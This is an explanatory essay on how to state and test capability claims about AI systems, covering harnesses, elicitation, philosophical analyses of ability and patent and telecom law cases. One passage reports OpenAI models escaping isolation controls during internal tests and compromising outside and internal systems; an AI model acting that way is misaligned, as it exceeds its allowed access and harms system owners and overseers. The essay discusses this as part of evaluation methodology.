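# What the hardware could do and what the configured system does: assessing capability claims about AI and computing systems

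## Hardware, model, settings and system

A company's server might run a payroll program in the morning and a language model, a program that produces text, in the afternoon, with no change to the hardware. The system computes tax deductions but cannot write a sentence while it runs payroll, and once it runs the language model it drafts letters but may well get the tax wrong. An engineer who has to say what this server "can" do could therefore give several truthful but conflicting answers.

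Capability claims matter more now that companies and governments test AI models before release and base decisions on the results. A test shows what a model did with particular software around it. The result may no longer hold if the developer, a customer or an attacker later changes that software or the model itself. Assessing a capability claim therefore starts with working out which parts of a system produce its behavior and who can change them.

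### The general-purpose computer

Most machines, such as kettles, are built for a particular job, so there is little gap between what they could do and what they do. The builders of a general-purpose computer leave the job open. Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), explained the idea through a human clerk who follows a book of rules and gets a different book for each new job. In the machine, a stored table of instructions replaces the book, and programming the machine means putting the right table into it. Turing showed that one such computer, given enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves in steps between definite states, though someone must program it afresh for each one. So, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new computing task.

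The philosopher James Moor later named this property in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). He called computers "logically malleable" because people can shape them to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. He thought the computer was the nearest thing we have to a universal tool.

The word "can" is ambiguous when applied to computers. "This server can translate German" might mean that some program would translate German if run on the server, fit in its memory and finish in a tolerable time. That is true of many servers, including many that have never processed any German. It might also mean that the software now on the server translates German, or that the company's technician could have it doing so by Friday. Memory and speed rule some things out, but within those limits you can tell little about what a given system does from the hardware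 alone. For example, one server might print payslips while another of the same model translates contracts.

### The layers of an AI system

A system built on a language model has more layers than a conventional program like payroll, which has two obvious ones, the machine and the software. To follow one request through these layers, suppose a clerk asks the afternoon system how many hours of overtime the warehouse staff worked last year.

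A question put to an AI system goes first to the harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. The harness combines the question with standing instructions and perhaps some documents. Other software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these go to the model. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of the model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training, determine those scores, and the hardware does the arithmetic.

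The software builds an answer one token at a time, using the model's scores to pick each token. Inference settings control how it picks from those scores and how much intermediate reasoning the model may generate before it replies.

The output may also be a request to use a tool, in this case to search the payroll database. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model can only express such a request and the harness has to carry it out. The harness first checks the permissions, which might let the system read the database freely but require the clerk's approval to change a record. It then runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating the process until there is an answer or the time runs out.

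| Layer | In the payroll office | Who can usually change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, memory, network links | The owner of the machine, or the cloud provider | Weeks or months to buy; minutes to rent |
| Weights | The model file | The developer, or anyone who holds a copy of the file | Minutes to swap one model for another; hours to months to train |
| Inference settings | How long the model reasons before replying | The user, or the company that sets the default | Seconds |
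| Harness | Standing instructions, memory, the loop that calls the model | The software's vendor; the customer in part | Seconds for an instruction; days or more for new code |
| Tools | Database search, a spreadsheet | The user or an administrator | Minutes, if the tool exists |
| Permissions | May read pay records, may not alter them | The user, within limits that an administrator sets | Seconds |

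The speeds are rough, typical values, and the third column depends a good deal on the user's rank. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a user can switch between approval modes with a keyboard shortcut. But according to Anthropic's glossary for the product, an organization's IT department can impose settings that no user can override, so a clerk may be unable to change a setting that an administrator could change in a minute.

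*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) splits the harness into eight components and separates permissions from sandboxing, the technical boundary around the files and networks that a process can reach. The two can fail independently. A process that stays inside its sandbox can still delete files there without authorization, and approval rules can't restrain a process that has already escaped. So saying that a system isn't allowed to do something is a different claim from saying that it has no way to do it, even when both are true.

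The quick-changing layers can noticeably affect how well a product works. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning made the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Until April 10, a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It removed the instruction four days later, after testing linked it to a 3% drop on one evaluation.

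Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. The software developer Simon Willison reasonably concluded that the models were not to blame, though he was relying on Anthropic's own account (Willison, 2026). Users could have restored the higher effort with a short command, and Anthropic added notices to tell them so, yet most stayed on the default. For most people, then, the default settings determine what the system does, even when they could change them.

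Faults in lower layers can have similar effects. Anthropic serves its models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each. In August 2025, a configuration error on its Google-chip servers gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this and two overlapping problems to bugs in its infrastructure, the software that runs and routes the model. No row in the table fully covers that software.

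The layers are also not fully separable. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that developers now train models with particular harnesses in the loop. A model may therefore be tuned to one harness and do worse in another that looks just as good on paper. The paper also observes that harnesses tend to get simpler as models improve, because models can do on their own what once required extra software. A capability can in effect move from the harness into the weights between releases.

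Some systems also alter their own setup. Claude Code can keep notes based on a user's corrections and load them at the start of later sessions, so the system may change between sessions without anyone editing it. Gertler and colleagues discuss agents (models that take actions through tools) that rewrite parts of their own harness during a run. For systems like these, a product name and version number are not enough to identify what was tested.

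### Terms for what a system can do

Because so many parts of a system can vary, it matters what a capability claim is about. In their philosophical analysis of "can", Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its core function alone and treat prompts, filters and sampling as background conditions. Gertler and colleagues argue that a score on a test of agents belongs to a model and its harness together. These positions are compatible. It makes sense to ask what a set of weights could do under various conditions, as long as we remember that every observation comes from one particular combination of weights and conditions.

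A configuration is everything set for a given run, including the weights, harness, tools, settings and budget. For example, it might be a certain version of a model at medium effort, with database search but no spreadsheet, and two minutes for each question. The definition includes the budget because a system that fails in two minutes may succeed in twenty.

As-configured capability is what the system reliably does in the configuration its owner deploys or a tester tests. Suppose the payroll assistant reads single payslips correctly but usually gets the total wrong when it adds up the year's overtime from three hundred of them. Then reading a payslip is an as-configured capability, but adding up the overtime is not, even if the total is occasionally right.

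Reachable capability is what the system could reliably do after changes that a named party could make with a stated amount of time or money. If the office's administrator could connect a spreadsheet in an afternoon, and the totals would then come out right, correct totals are reachable for the administrator but not for a clerk without administrator rights. The definition includes the party and the time or money because without them almost anything a computer can do would count as reachable.

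A latent capability is one that is already present in the weights but does not show in the current configuration. For example, the assistant may be instructed to reply only in English although the model writes good Polish, which appears once the instruction is deleted. The spreadsheet case is different because the new tool does the adding, so correct totals would not show that the model could already add.

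Elicitation means changing prompts, settings, tools, harness or weights to find a model's best performance. A simple example is rewriting a vague question as a list of steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, lists several more in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: giving the model a command line or internet access, generating many answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticize one another. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training computation would have.

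The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance measured in a test and the best performance that was reachable. If one team gets 60 correct answers out of 100 and a second team, with a better prompt, reliably gets 80 from the same model, the first team's gap was at least 20 points. It could be larger, because a third team might do better than the second. Nobody observes the best reachable performance directly, so the true size of a gap stays unknown.

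Fine-tuning is further training that changes a trained model's weights, for instance on two thousand old payroll questions with their correct answers. Held-out tasks are test tasks that the people improving a configuration do not see until they have finished, such as a hundred payroll questions in a locked folder. If they tune the prompt on the same questions they later use for the test, the score may rise only because the prompt fits those questions.

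"Harness" also has a second meaning. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from armor and horse tack to software testing, where a test harness is the code that runs a program under controlled conditions. AI researchers adopted the term for the software that gives a model its test tasks and scores the results. This evaluation harness measures the work from outside, while the harness in an AI system takes part in the work. A single test may well involve both.

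### Two errors

People who reason about what a computer or a model can do tend to go wrong in one of two directions.

Knowing what a system's hardware could do is not enough to infer what the system does. An inspector who finds powerful AI chips in a payroll office has evidence that the office could run a large language model. Whether it does depends on whether anyone has installed the weights, written or bought a harness, and connected them to the office's files. Turing's universality result doesn't show that the office runs one, because it describes what happens once someone has supplied the program.

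People can make the same mistake about a model as about hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems as well as some of OpenAI's own. Gertler and colleagues, who recount the episode, note that these tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products. OpenAI then ran preliminary experiments to measure how readily its models attacked systems outside their assignment. It reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run in a production harness with its system prompt instead of the research setup. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to one evaluation. Still, anyone who assumed the product would behave as the models did in the research runs could have been badly wrong.

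It would be equally wrong to conclude from the low rate in the product that the models could not carry out such attacks, because a system may be capable of things it does not do in its present setup. This mistake is easy to make even when nobody has restricted the system. On a set of 50 mobile-app programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in a harness named OpenCode and 12% in one named Cursor. These are small numbers, roughly one success against six, and the two runs did not use equal amounts of computation, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the harness design. But a tester who had only OpenCode would have seen the model almost never succeed, and might have reported that it cannot do the work. UK AISI worries that testers who stop too early will underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of the same model.

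Turing's question about thinking machines avoids both errors. He asked whether one particular computer could pass for a human in a typed conversation if it had adequate storage, more speed and an appropriate program. He was not asking about computers in general or about the Manchester machine as it then stood. He estimated that the task would take about a billion binary digits of storage, far more than the roughly 165,000 the Manchester machine held.

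## How to state a capability claim so that it can be tested

Turing's question was specific enough that people knew roughly what they would have to build to answer it. Claims about what AI models can do are often much vaguer. Suppose the technician in the payroll office reports that "this model cannot add up a year's overtime". She may have asked it once or a hundred times, with or without a spreadsheet. A colleague who disagrees would not know what result would prove either of them right.

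Harding and Sharadin work out what capability claims mean by starting with a test that is clearly too simple and then fixing it. Their account covers most of what a claim needs to be testable, but it has difficulty with models that refuse a task and harnesses that do part of the task.

### Why one question is not enough

Testers have to decide what counts as doing the task. Harding and Sharadin use the example of testing whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the testers already know about it. The testers also choose the background conditions, such as the lighting and how long he may look. For a model that adds numbers, each query is a pair of numbers. The background conditions are the prompt that turns the pair into a question, the inference settings and the harness.

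In the naive test, testers query the model once, under one set of conditions, and conclude from its success or failure whether it has the ability.

A single correct answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any text, including the right answer to any question, but hardly anyone would say that it can do arithmetic. A single failure is just as hard to interpret. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may miss one item because the wording was ambiguous or because the scoring software misread the answer. So testers need many queries, and the model has to succeed on them reliably.

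How reliably a model must succeed to count as capable depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that a single success at producing something like hate speech, in any situation, might be a concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a given computing budget. Below the first, a tiny probability, success is practically impossible, and above the second, which is much higher, the model solves the task dependably. A model that gets the overtime total right in 10% of runs falls between the two, so it would be misleading to say either that it can do the task or that it cannot.

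The number of attempts matters too. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. That would be very useful to someone trying to break into a server, who can see at once when an attempt has worked, but it is little use to the payroll clerk, who can't tell which of the 20 totals is right.

### Competence and performance

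Asking more questions does not help if the test conditions are bad. Kevin might misjudge a hundred vases in a dim room and still be able to identify Ming vases in good light. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying capacity "competence" and its use on a given occasion "performance". Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to models because changing the prompt, the way tokens are sampled or the way text is split into tokens can raise a score without changing the weights.

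Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always means missing competence. They discuss testing a model's grammar either by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical or by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences that differ only in the feature of interest. The first method also requires the model to answer questions about grammar, which is a separate skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track a character's mistaken belief. A model that cannot reply in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

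One way to allow for this is to let the conditions vary. Harding and Sharadin describe an "orthodox analysis", on which a model can do a task if there is at least one set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the queries. They think most people who work on machine learning have something like this in mind.

Other definitions are stricter about the conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, is well above a baseline and stays there under small changes of wording. Suppose a model scores 90% with one prompt and 10% with each of nine others. Under the orthodox analysis, the model has the ability. Under the averaging definition with a baseline of 20%, it does not, because its average is only 18%. Neither answer is wrong, and which one is useful depends on the purpose.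 A customer who will phrase questions in her own way should care about the average, while a tester worried about a determined attacker should care about the best prompt.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Another weakness of the orthodox analysis is that a model can succeed reliably by doing something else. Kevin might have memorized every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the vases by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones.

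On Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", but they don't claim that models have intentions. They propose to detect it by changing the input and checking that the output changes when, and only when, the change matters to the task.

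Their example is "What is 23 + 34?", to which a model replies "57". The answer should change if 23 is replaced with 24, but not if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". They compare the plain question with two versions that begin with an instruction. A model that can add and follows instructions should produce the results below.

| Instruction before the question | Answer after 23 becomes 24 | Answer after "+" becomes "plus" | Is the model trying to add? |
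|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever I ask | 57 | 57 | No, because the first change should have altered the answer |
| Output a random number between 50 and 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No, because the second change should have left the answer alone |

Trying to do a task is separate from succeeding at it. A model that answered 56, then 57 after the first change and 56 after the second, would look like it was adding but getting the answer slightly wrong, so it would count as having tried and failed.

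The same approach has exposed shortcuts in real models. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. The researchers wrote new examples in which these rules gave the wrong answer, and BERT's performance fell. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorized much of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

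The test does not suit every task. In translation, almost any change to the input should change the output, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. The test also cannot distinguish two processes that give the same outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge both limits and suggest that researchers may sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings instead.

### Models that do not try

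The condition about trying is most useful when a model refuses. Developers train models on human preferences partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. According to Harding and Sharadin, this training mostly leaves a model as good at the harmful task as before but makes it much less likely to try. Their evaluation procedure therefore discards outputs that are not attempts and measures how often the rest succeed.

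A model's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured over attempts or over all requests. Suppose a model gets 1,000 requests, attempts 50 and succeeds on 48. It succeeds on 96% of attempts but only 4.8% of requests. Someone worried about what an attacker could get out of the model needs the higher figure, and someone who wants to know what ordinary users will see needs the lower one. A percentage reported without its denominator could be either. The claim that a model succeeds whenever it tries is also trivially true of a model that never tries, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

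Philosophers found a related problem long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reviews the older idea that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Keith Lehrer objected with the case of someone who has a pathological aversion to red candy. This person would take a piece if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one.

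Harding and Sharadin accept that an imaginary model could pose the same problem for them. If training ensured that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, we would probably say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that some action leading to the task be available to the model, and measuring availability by how likely the model is to take that action. But that likelihood depends on the prompt and the settings, so this requirement gives a definite answer only if the claim specifies what a tester may do to get the model to try.

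Another objection is weaker. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt that she surely had the ability to make, so it isn't true that she would have made it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin require only reliable success, so one miss does not show that a golfer or a model lacks an ability.

### What belongs to the model, and where it has to work

Harding and Sharadin define a model narrowly, as its core function alone. They defend this definition with the general rule that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may count as part of it. Testers routinely vary prompts and sampling settings, so these are not part of the model. When a harness chains many model calls together in a complicated way, Harding and Sharadin think it can be appropriate to treat the whole system as a new model.

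They regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. Under the rule, if every tester used the vendor's harness, that harness could count as part of the model. Once somebody tested the same weights in another harness, the vendor's harness would become a background condition, even though the vendor's product hadn't changed. Two people could then disagree about what "the model" can do while agreeing about every test result. It is safer to name the subject of a claim explicitly than to rely on the word "model".

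The place where a system has to work also matters. Philosophers distinguish general from specific abilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, while the other is miles from a court and has neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player on the court has the specific ability.

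Harding and Sharadin describe a similar notion for models, an ability specific to a deployment. To test for it, they draw queries from those the model will receive in use, hold fixed whatever the developer controls, and vary only what the user can change, which is often just the prompt. Suppose a company filters a model's output so that no harmful text reaches users. The model keeps its general ability to write such text but lacks the ability in that deployment.

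A model that has memorized its answers may still be adequate in a deployment where no new questions come up. Similarly, an auction house that handles only vases Kevin has memorized could safely employ him to spot forgeries, even though he couldn't judge any other vase.

Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* distinguishes two ways an ability can be general: someone can have it without an opportunity to use it, or it can cover a wide range of circumstances. The filtered model lacks an opportunity, whereas Kevin has plenty of opportunity but a narrow range. A buyer who hears that a model has a "general ability" to read payslips should ask which sense is meant. The claim could mean that the model reads every kind of payslip, or that it reads only the kind in the test and needs software the office doesn't have.

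### When the harness does the work

Both the orthodox and the conditional analysis require only that the model succeed under some set of background conditions. The harness is one of those conditions, so a tester could apparently choose a harness that contains a calculator, or even a list of answers, and credit the model with the result.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), various models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, which was weaker than most of them. The tasks came from four tests of reasoning about what people believe and want. Each model saw a 5% sample with the answers and could revise its harness, and the researchers then ran the finished version on 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 on its own and 0.912 with the best harness. But a harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.879 with code or fixed rules answering essentially every question, so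 GPT-5.4-mini can have contributed very little to that score.

Qian and colleagues suggest that harnesses mainly recover competence the model already has but does not reliably use. They cite larger gains where the model had more room to improve (a correlation of 0.75). This is weak evidence, because if the harness's code answered every question correctly, the gain would exactly equal the room for improvement, whatever the model's weights contained.

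Harding and Sharadin foresee the problem and call such conditions "gerrymandered". Their example is a prompt that already contains the answer, so the model merely repeats it. The requirement that the model try is supposed to exclude these cases. It clearly does when code produces the answer without the model, because there is then no model output to explain.

A claim about what a model can do is harder to test when code works out the answer and passes it to the model to put into words. If a tester changes 23 to 24 in the user's question, the code recalculates and the final answer changes correctly. If the tester writes "plus" instead of "+", the answer stays the same. The system passes both tests, although the model has only copied a number. To detect this, the tester has to keep the question the same and change the result the code passes to the model, say from 57 to 61. If the model then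 answers 61, it is copying. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses a comparable method, scoring a model on a task first without earlier results, then with correct ones and then with false ones.

Many harnesses do part of the work in less obvious ways. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, notes that outside support may supply a finished result, store something the model produced or carry out part of the reasoning, and that a difference in scores does not show which of these happened. In such cases, the conditional analysis doesn't settle how much the model and a tool each contributed. Finding that out takes further experiments, but a claim about the model and harness together doesn't need them.

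### A form with six entries

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition makes claims testable, but it excludes abilities that a poor protocol fails to reveal. Wu asks for a more detailed claim that specifies who or what has the capacity, when, for which family of tasks, and with which inputs and resources. Combining these requirements with the problems above gives a form with six entries.

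- **Subject:** the weights alone, or the weights with a particular harness.
- **Task:** the kind of question and what counts as a correct answer.
- **Success rate:** the threshold, whether it applies to all requests or only to attempts, and whether it is an average over prompts or the best result.
- **Held fixed:** everything the tester may not change.
- **May vary:** everything the tester may change, which depends partly on who is able to make the change.
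- **Budget:** the time, money and number of attempts, both for improving the configuration and for answering each question.

The task entry needs particular care because a phrase like "can navigate" covers two different skills, using a map and building one. Wu describes two route planners with the same map and the same search program. They give identical answers to every possible question about that map, so questions about it can't show that only one of them can build a new map from reports about another place.

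The technician's claim that "this model cannot add up a year's overtime" could mean any of the following.

| Entry | The assistant as installed | The model without tools | The model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The weights and the vendor's harness | The weights alone | The weights and any harness the administrator can set up |
| Task | Give the exact total from 300 payslips | The same | The same |
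| Success rate | Below 90% of all requests, averaged over the clerks' wordings | Below 90% of all requests with any permitted prompt | Below 90% of all requests in any permitted configuration |
| Held fixed | Weights, harness, tools and settings | Weights; no spreadsheet, calculator or code | Weights |
| May vary | The clerks' wording | Prompts and inference settings | Prompts, settings, harness and tools |
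| Budget | One attempt of two minutes per question | One attempt of twenty minutes per question; a week to look for better prompts | One attempt of two minutes per question; an afternoon to connect tools |

Testing the installed assistant on a hundred typical questions from the clerks would largely settle the claim about it. The claims about the model with and without tools are harder to confirm, because they cover every permitted configuration and nobody can try them all. They are easier to refute. For example, if the model without tools answered 98 out of 100 fresh questions correctly with one prompt, that would be strong evidence against the claim about it.

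The answers may well differ. If the installed assistant gets 30 of 100 totals right, and 99 once the administrator has connected a spreadsheet, the technician is right about the assistant as installed and her colleague about the model with tools. Neither result would settle the claim about the model without tools.

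## Which changes to a system should count

The technician and her colleague disagree mainly about the form's entry for what a tester may vary. He thinks a spreadsheet should count and she doesn't, and no test of the assistant can show who is right. Courts have had to settle similar disagreements about ordinary computers and phones, because some patents and laws apply to a machine based on what it is capable of doing. Judges have had to decide whether a function counts if someone must first buy a key, install a program or download an app.

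### Locked software and missing software

A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from making, selling or using. Some claims cover a method, and a company infringes them only by carrying out every step. Others cover a device or a program. Depending on the wording, a product can infringe a device claim just by being able to do something, even if nobody has made it do so. The four patent cases below went to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

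The software company Finjan held patents on proactive scanning, a way of catching previously unidentified viruses and other online threats. Secure Computing and two other companies sold three security products, each containing the code for eight modules, three of which offered proactive scanning. The sellers locked all eight, and customers bought a separate key for each one they wanted. When Finjan sued, the sellers argued that a locked module was in practice the same as one the customer had never received.

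Judge Linn (2010), in *Finjan v. Secure Computing*, rejected this argument. Finjan's device claims described software written for a certain purpose and did not require anyone to have switched it on. The code was already in the products when they were sold, which Linn compared to an engine being in a car even when the car is off. There was also no evidence that customers had to modify the code to use it.

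The court found that the sellers had infringed Finjan's claims about what their products could do, but not its method claims, which covered carrying out the scanning. Finjan's only evidence that the sellers had performed the scanning was a file from a test in Germany, and the patents covered only acts in the United States.

In Nazomi's case, the devices had the necessary hardware but lacked the software to use it. Nazomi had patented a processor that could run both the instructions most modern chips use and the different kind that Java programs use. Western Digital and Sling Media sold consumer devices with an ARM processor design that included Jazelle, a set of circuits for running Java faster. ARM's customers use the design in products from smartphones to refrigerators, so many of them don't need some of its features. Jazelle needed a software package called JTEK, which manufacturers could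 license from ARM for a fee. Neither Western Digital nor Sling Media had licensed or installed it. According to the trial court's order, available from Justia, there was no evidence that anyone had ever used Jazelle without a JTEK license.

In *Nazomi Communications, Inc. v. Nokia Corporation* (2014), Nazomi argued that the circuits alone infringed its patents. The court disagreed because the patents claimed hardware and software that could do the job together. Judge Dyk distinguished the case from Finjan's case, where the code was already on the product. Installing the JTEK software would be "adding new functionality" and so would modify the device. The companies also said that nobody could install JTEK without hacking the devices, but Dyk saw no need to decide this, since even an easy installation would be a modification. Judge Lourie agreed with the result but didn't join this part of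 the opinion. He thought it was enough that the hardware could not do the job without the software.

The two situations would look much alike to a buyer, because in both someone pays a fee and the machine gains a function. They differ in where the code was before the payment. If Secure Computing had delivered each module only when it delivered the key, it would have had a much better defense, although its customers would have noticed little difference.

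### Programmable devices and functions nobody has seen

Typhoon Touch Technologies took a broader view of capability when it sued Dell, Lenovo and other makers of laptops, tablets and phones. Its patents described a portable touch-screen computer with a "memory for storing" a data collection program and a "processor for executing" it. Typhoon argued that a device infringed if someone could program it to do these things. In *Typhoon Touch v. Dell Inc* (2011), the Federal Circuit rejected this and required that the device actually be programmed or configured for the function. The patents described a computer specially adapted to data collection, and Typhoon had narrowed its claims to get them approved. Earlier decisions had also refused to find infringement merely because somebody could modify a product. On Typhoon's reading, these parts of the patents would have covered almost any portable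 touch-screen computer, because of the universality that Turing described.

A modification can be very small. Dyk recalls an earlier case about a patent on a device with a rotating camera. The accused product's camera was fixed, but it would turn if someone loosened its screws. The court thought loosening the screws was a modification, so the patent owner was unlikely to prove infringement.

However, the wording of a claim can change the answer. In Intel v. U.S. International Trade Commission (1991), the patent claim required only "programmable selection means", and the accused product infringed because someone could program it in the relevant way. Judges in these cases interpret a particular claim, so they don't need a theory of what every computer "can" do. The form in the previous section requires people to write down which changes they mean, so that claims about AI models can be assessed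 in the same way.

In the most recent of the four cases, INVT SPE v. International Trade Commission (2022), nobody had shown that any device performed the function at issue. The case, published in full by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, was about how phones exchange data with base stations. In INVT's patent, a phone chooses settings for encoding data and sends its choice to the base station. It then receives data encoded with those same settings and decodes it. On the networks in question, the phone had 16 combinations to choose from. The base station made its own choice from many more, using a table with almost 3,000 entries.

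In INVT's patent case, whether a phone had the claimed capability depended partly on equipment that belonged to someone else. INVT argued that a phone must be able to decode whatever the base station sends, including data encoded with settings the phone itself chose. The court agreed that the patent covered a capability, but it required proof that the unmodified phone would perform the whole function at least once in the environment the patent described. INVT had no evidence that a base station had ever chosen the phone's settings. An expert for the other side accepted that a phone would have to handle such data if this happened, but said he didn't know if it ever did.

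### The phone that could become an autodialer

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts uninvited calls made with automatic dialing equipment. According to the law firm Sidley (2018), the act defines an autodialer as equipment with "the capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. In 2015, according to JD Supra, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, interpreted "capacity" broadly to include features that someone could add through software changes, such as an app download.

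Companies affected by the order challenged it, and in ACA International v. FCC (2018) the federal appeals court in Washington set this part aside. According to the Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency’s Robocall Ruling* (2018), the main reason was that a user can easily download software that turns a smartphone into an autodialer, so on the FCC's reading every smartphone already was one. The law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani notes that the court credited FCC chairman Ajit Pai, who had dissented from the 2015 order, with spotting how broad the reading was.

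Rather than simply replacing potential capacity with present capacity, the court thought it more useful to ask how much the change requires, from "the simple flipping of a switch" to "a top-to-bottom reconstruction of the equipment". In a passage that LexBlog quotes, it observes that nearly any idea of capacity involves a future state in which the equipment works and some act that brings it about, since even a telephone with a built-in autodialer mode needs someone to press the button.

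Downloading an app is much closer to flipping a switch than to rebuilding a phone, so the FCC would have had a good argument if effort were the only consideration. But the breadth of its reading counted against it, because a definition meant to single out a type of equipment does little good if it includes nearly everyone's phone.

### Applying the courts' tests to AI models

The courts asked whether a function was present, whether a change unlocked or added it, and whether the change was ordinary use or a modification. These questions work fairly well for products made of separate parts, but they are much harder to answer for AI models.

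One of Secure Computing's own executives testified that its scanning code was in the products. Nobody can inspect a model's weights in the same way and find a module for adding up overtime. Training adjusts the weights together, and many of the same numbers may be involved in reading payslips, writing Polish and refusing a request. Testers therefore usually infer that a capability is present from the model's success in some configuration. This makes the test somewhat circular, because we need to know whether the capability is present to decide which changes to allow, but we have to make some changes to find out.

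Unlocking a capability is also hard to distinguish from adding one. A product key clearly only unlocks, because it contains no scanning code, but a prompt can do both. "Reply in Polish" gives a model almost no information about Polish, whereas twenty pages of tax rules with worked examples may supply most of what a payroll assistant needs. Many prompts fall between these two. Fine-tuning is even harder to classify, because it changes the same weights that stored the model's earlier capabilities.

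Whether a change counts as ordinary use depends largely on what the vendor allows. Camera makers do not normally invite customers to loosen the screws, but AI vendors encourage customers to write their own instructions and connect their own tools, and some sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer who buys fine-tuning is making ordinary use of the product. A thief who trains stolen weights on the same examples is not, but could end up with much the same model. The distinction may help a patent court, which has to decide who is responsible for the result, but it is of little use to a tester who wants to know what the model can do.

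The INVT court required at least one demonstration of the capability. One successful run is good evidence about a conventional program that does the same thing every time, but a language model may succeed once by luck. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the capability exists. That is reasonable when a patent owner wants money from a phone company, but it would be reckless in safety testing, because testers would treat every dangerous capability that nobody had yet demonstrated as absent.

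The court's point about the base station applies more easily to AI. Suppose the payroll assistant could file tax returns if the tax office accepted automated filings. While the office refuses them, neither the clerk nor the administrator can get the assistant to file a return.

The test from the autodialer case, which asks how much a change requires, suits AI models better than the other tests because nobody has to establish where in the system a capability was beforehand. It is also close to the definition of reachable capability, which includes the resources needed. But those resources depend on who makes the change, and the amount needed can fall suddenly. A programmer may need a month to write a good harness, but once she publishes it, everyone else can download it in a minute.

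### Testing the system as deployed or what is within reach

AI evaluators have a similar dispute about which changes a test should allow. Some test the system as its owner deploys it, while others test what it could do after changes that someone is able to make.

One reason to test the deployed system is that it's the one people use. If a clerk gets a wrong overtime total, it doesn't help her that another harness would have got it right. While most Claude Code users stayed on the lowered reasoning effort in the spring of 2026, a test at high effort would have measured a product few of them were using. Changing the setup can also make a system look more dangerous than it is in use, as OpenAI's research setup seems to have done.

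Tests of a deployed system also cover one specified configuration, so another team can repeat them and check the results. A search for everything the system could be made to do never ends, because there is always another prompt to try. Without a limit on the permitted changes, such a search also has the same problem as the FCC's reading of "capacity". With enough further training, someone could give most large models most of the skills that any similar model has, so a rule based on that possibility would hardly distinguish one model from another. Developers would also have less reason to build safeguards if regulators looked only at tests run with the safeguards removed.

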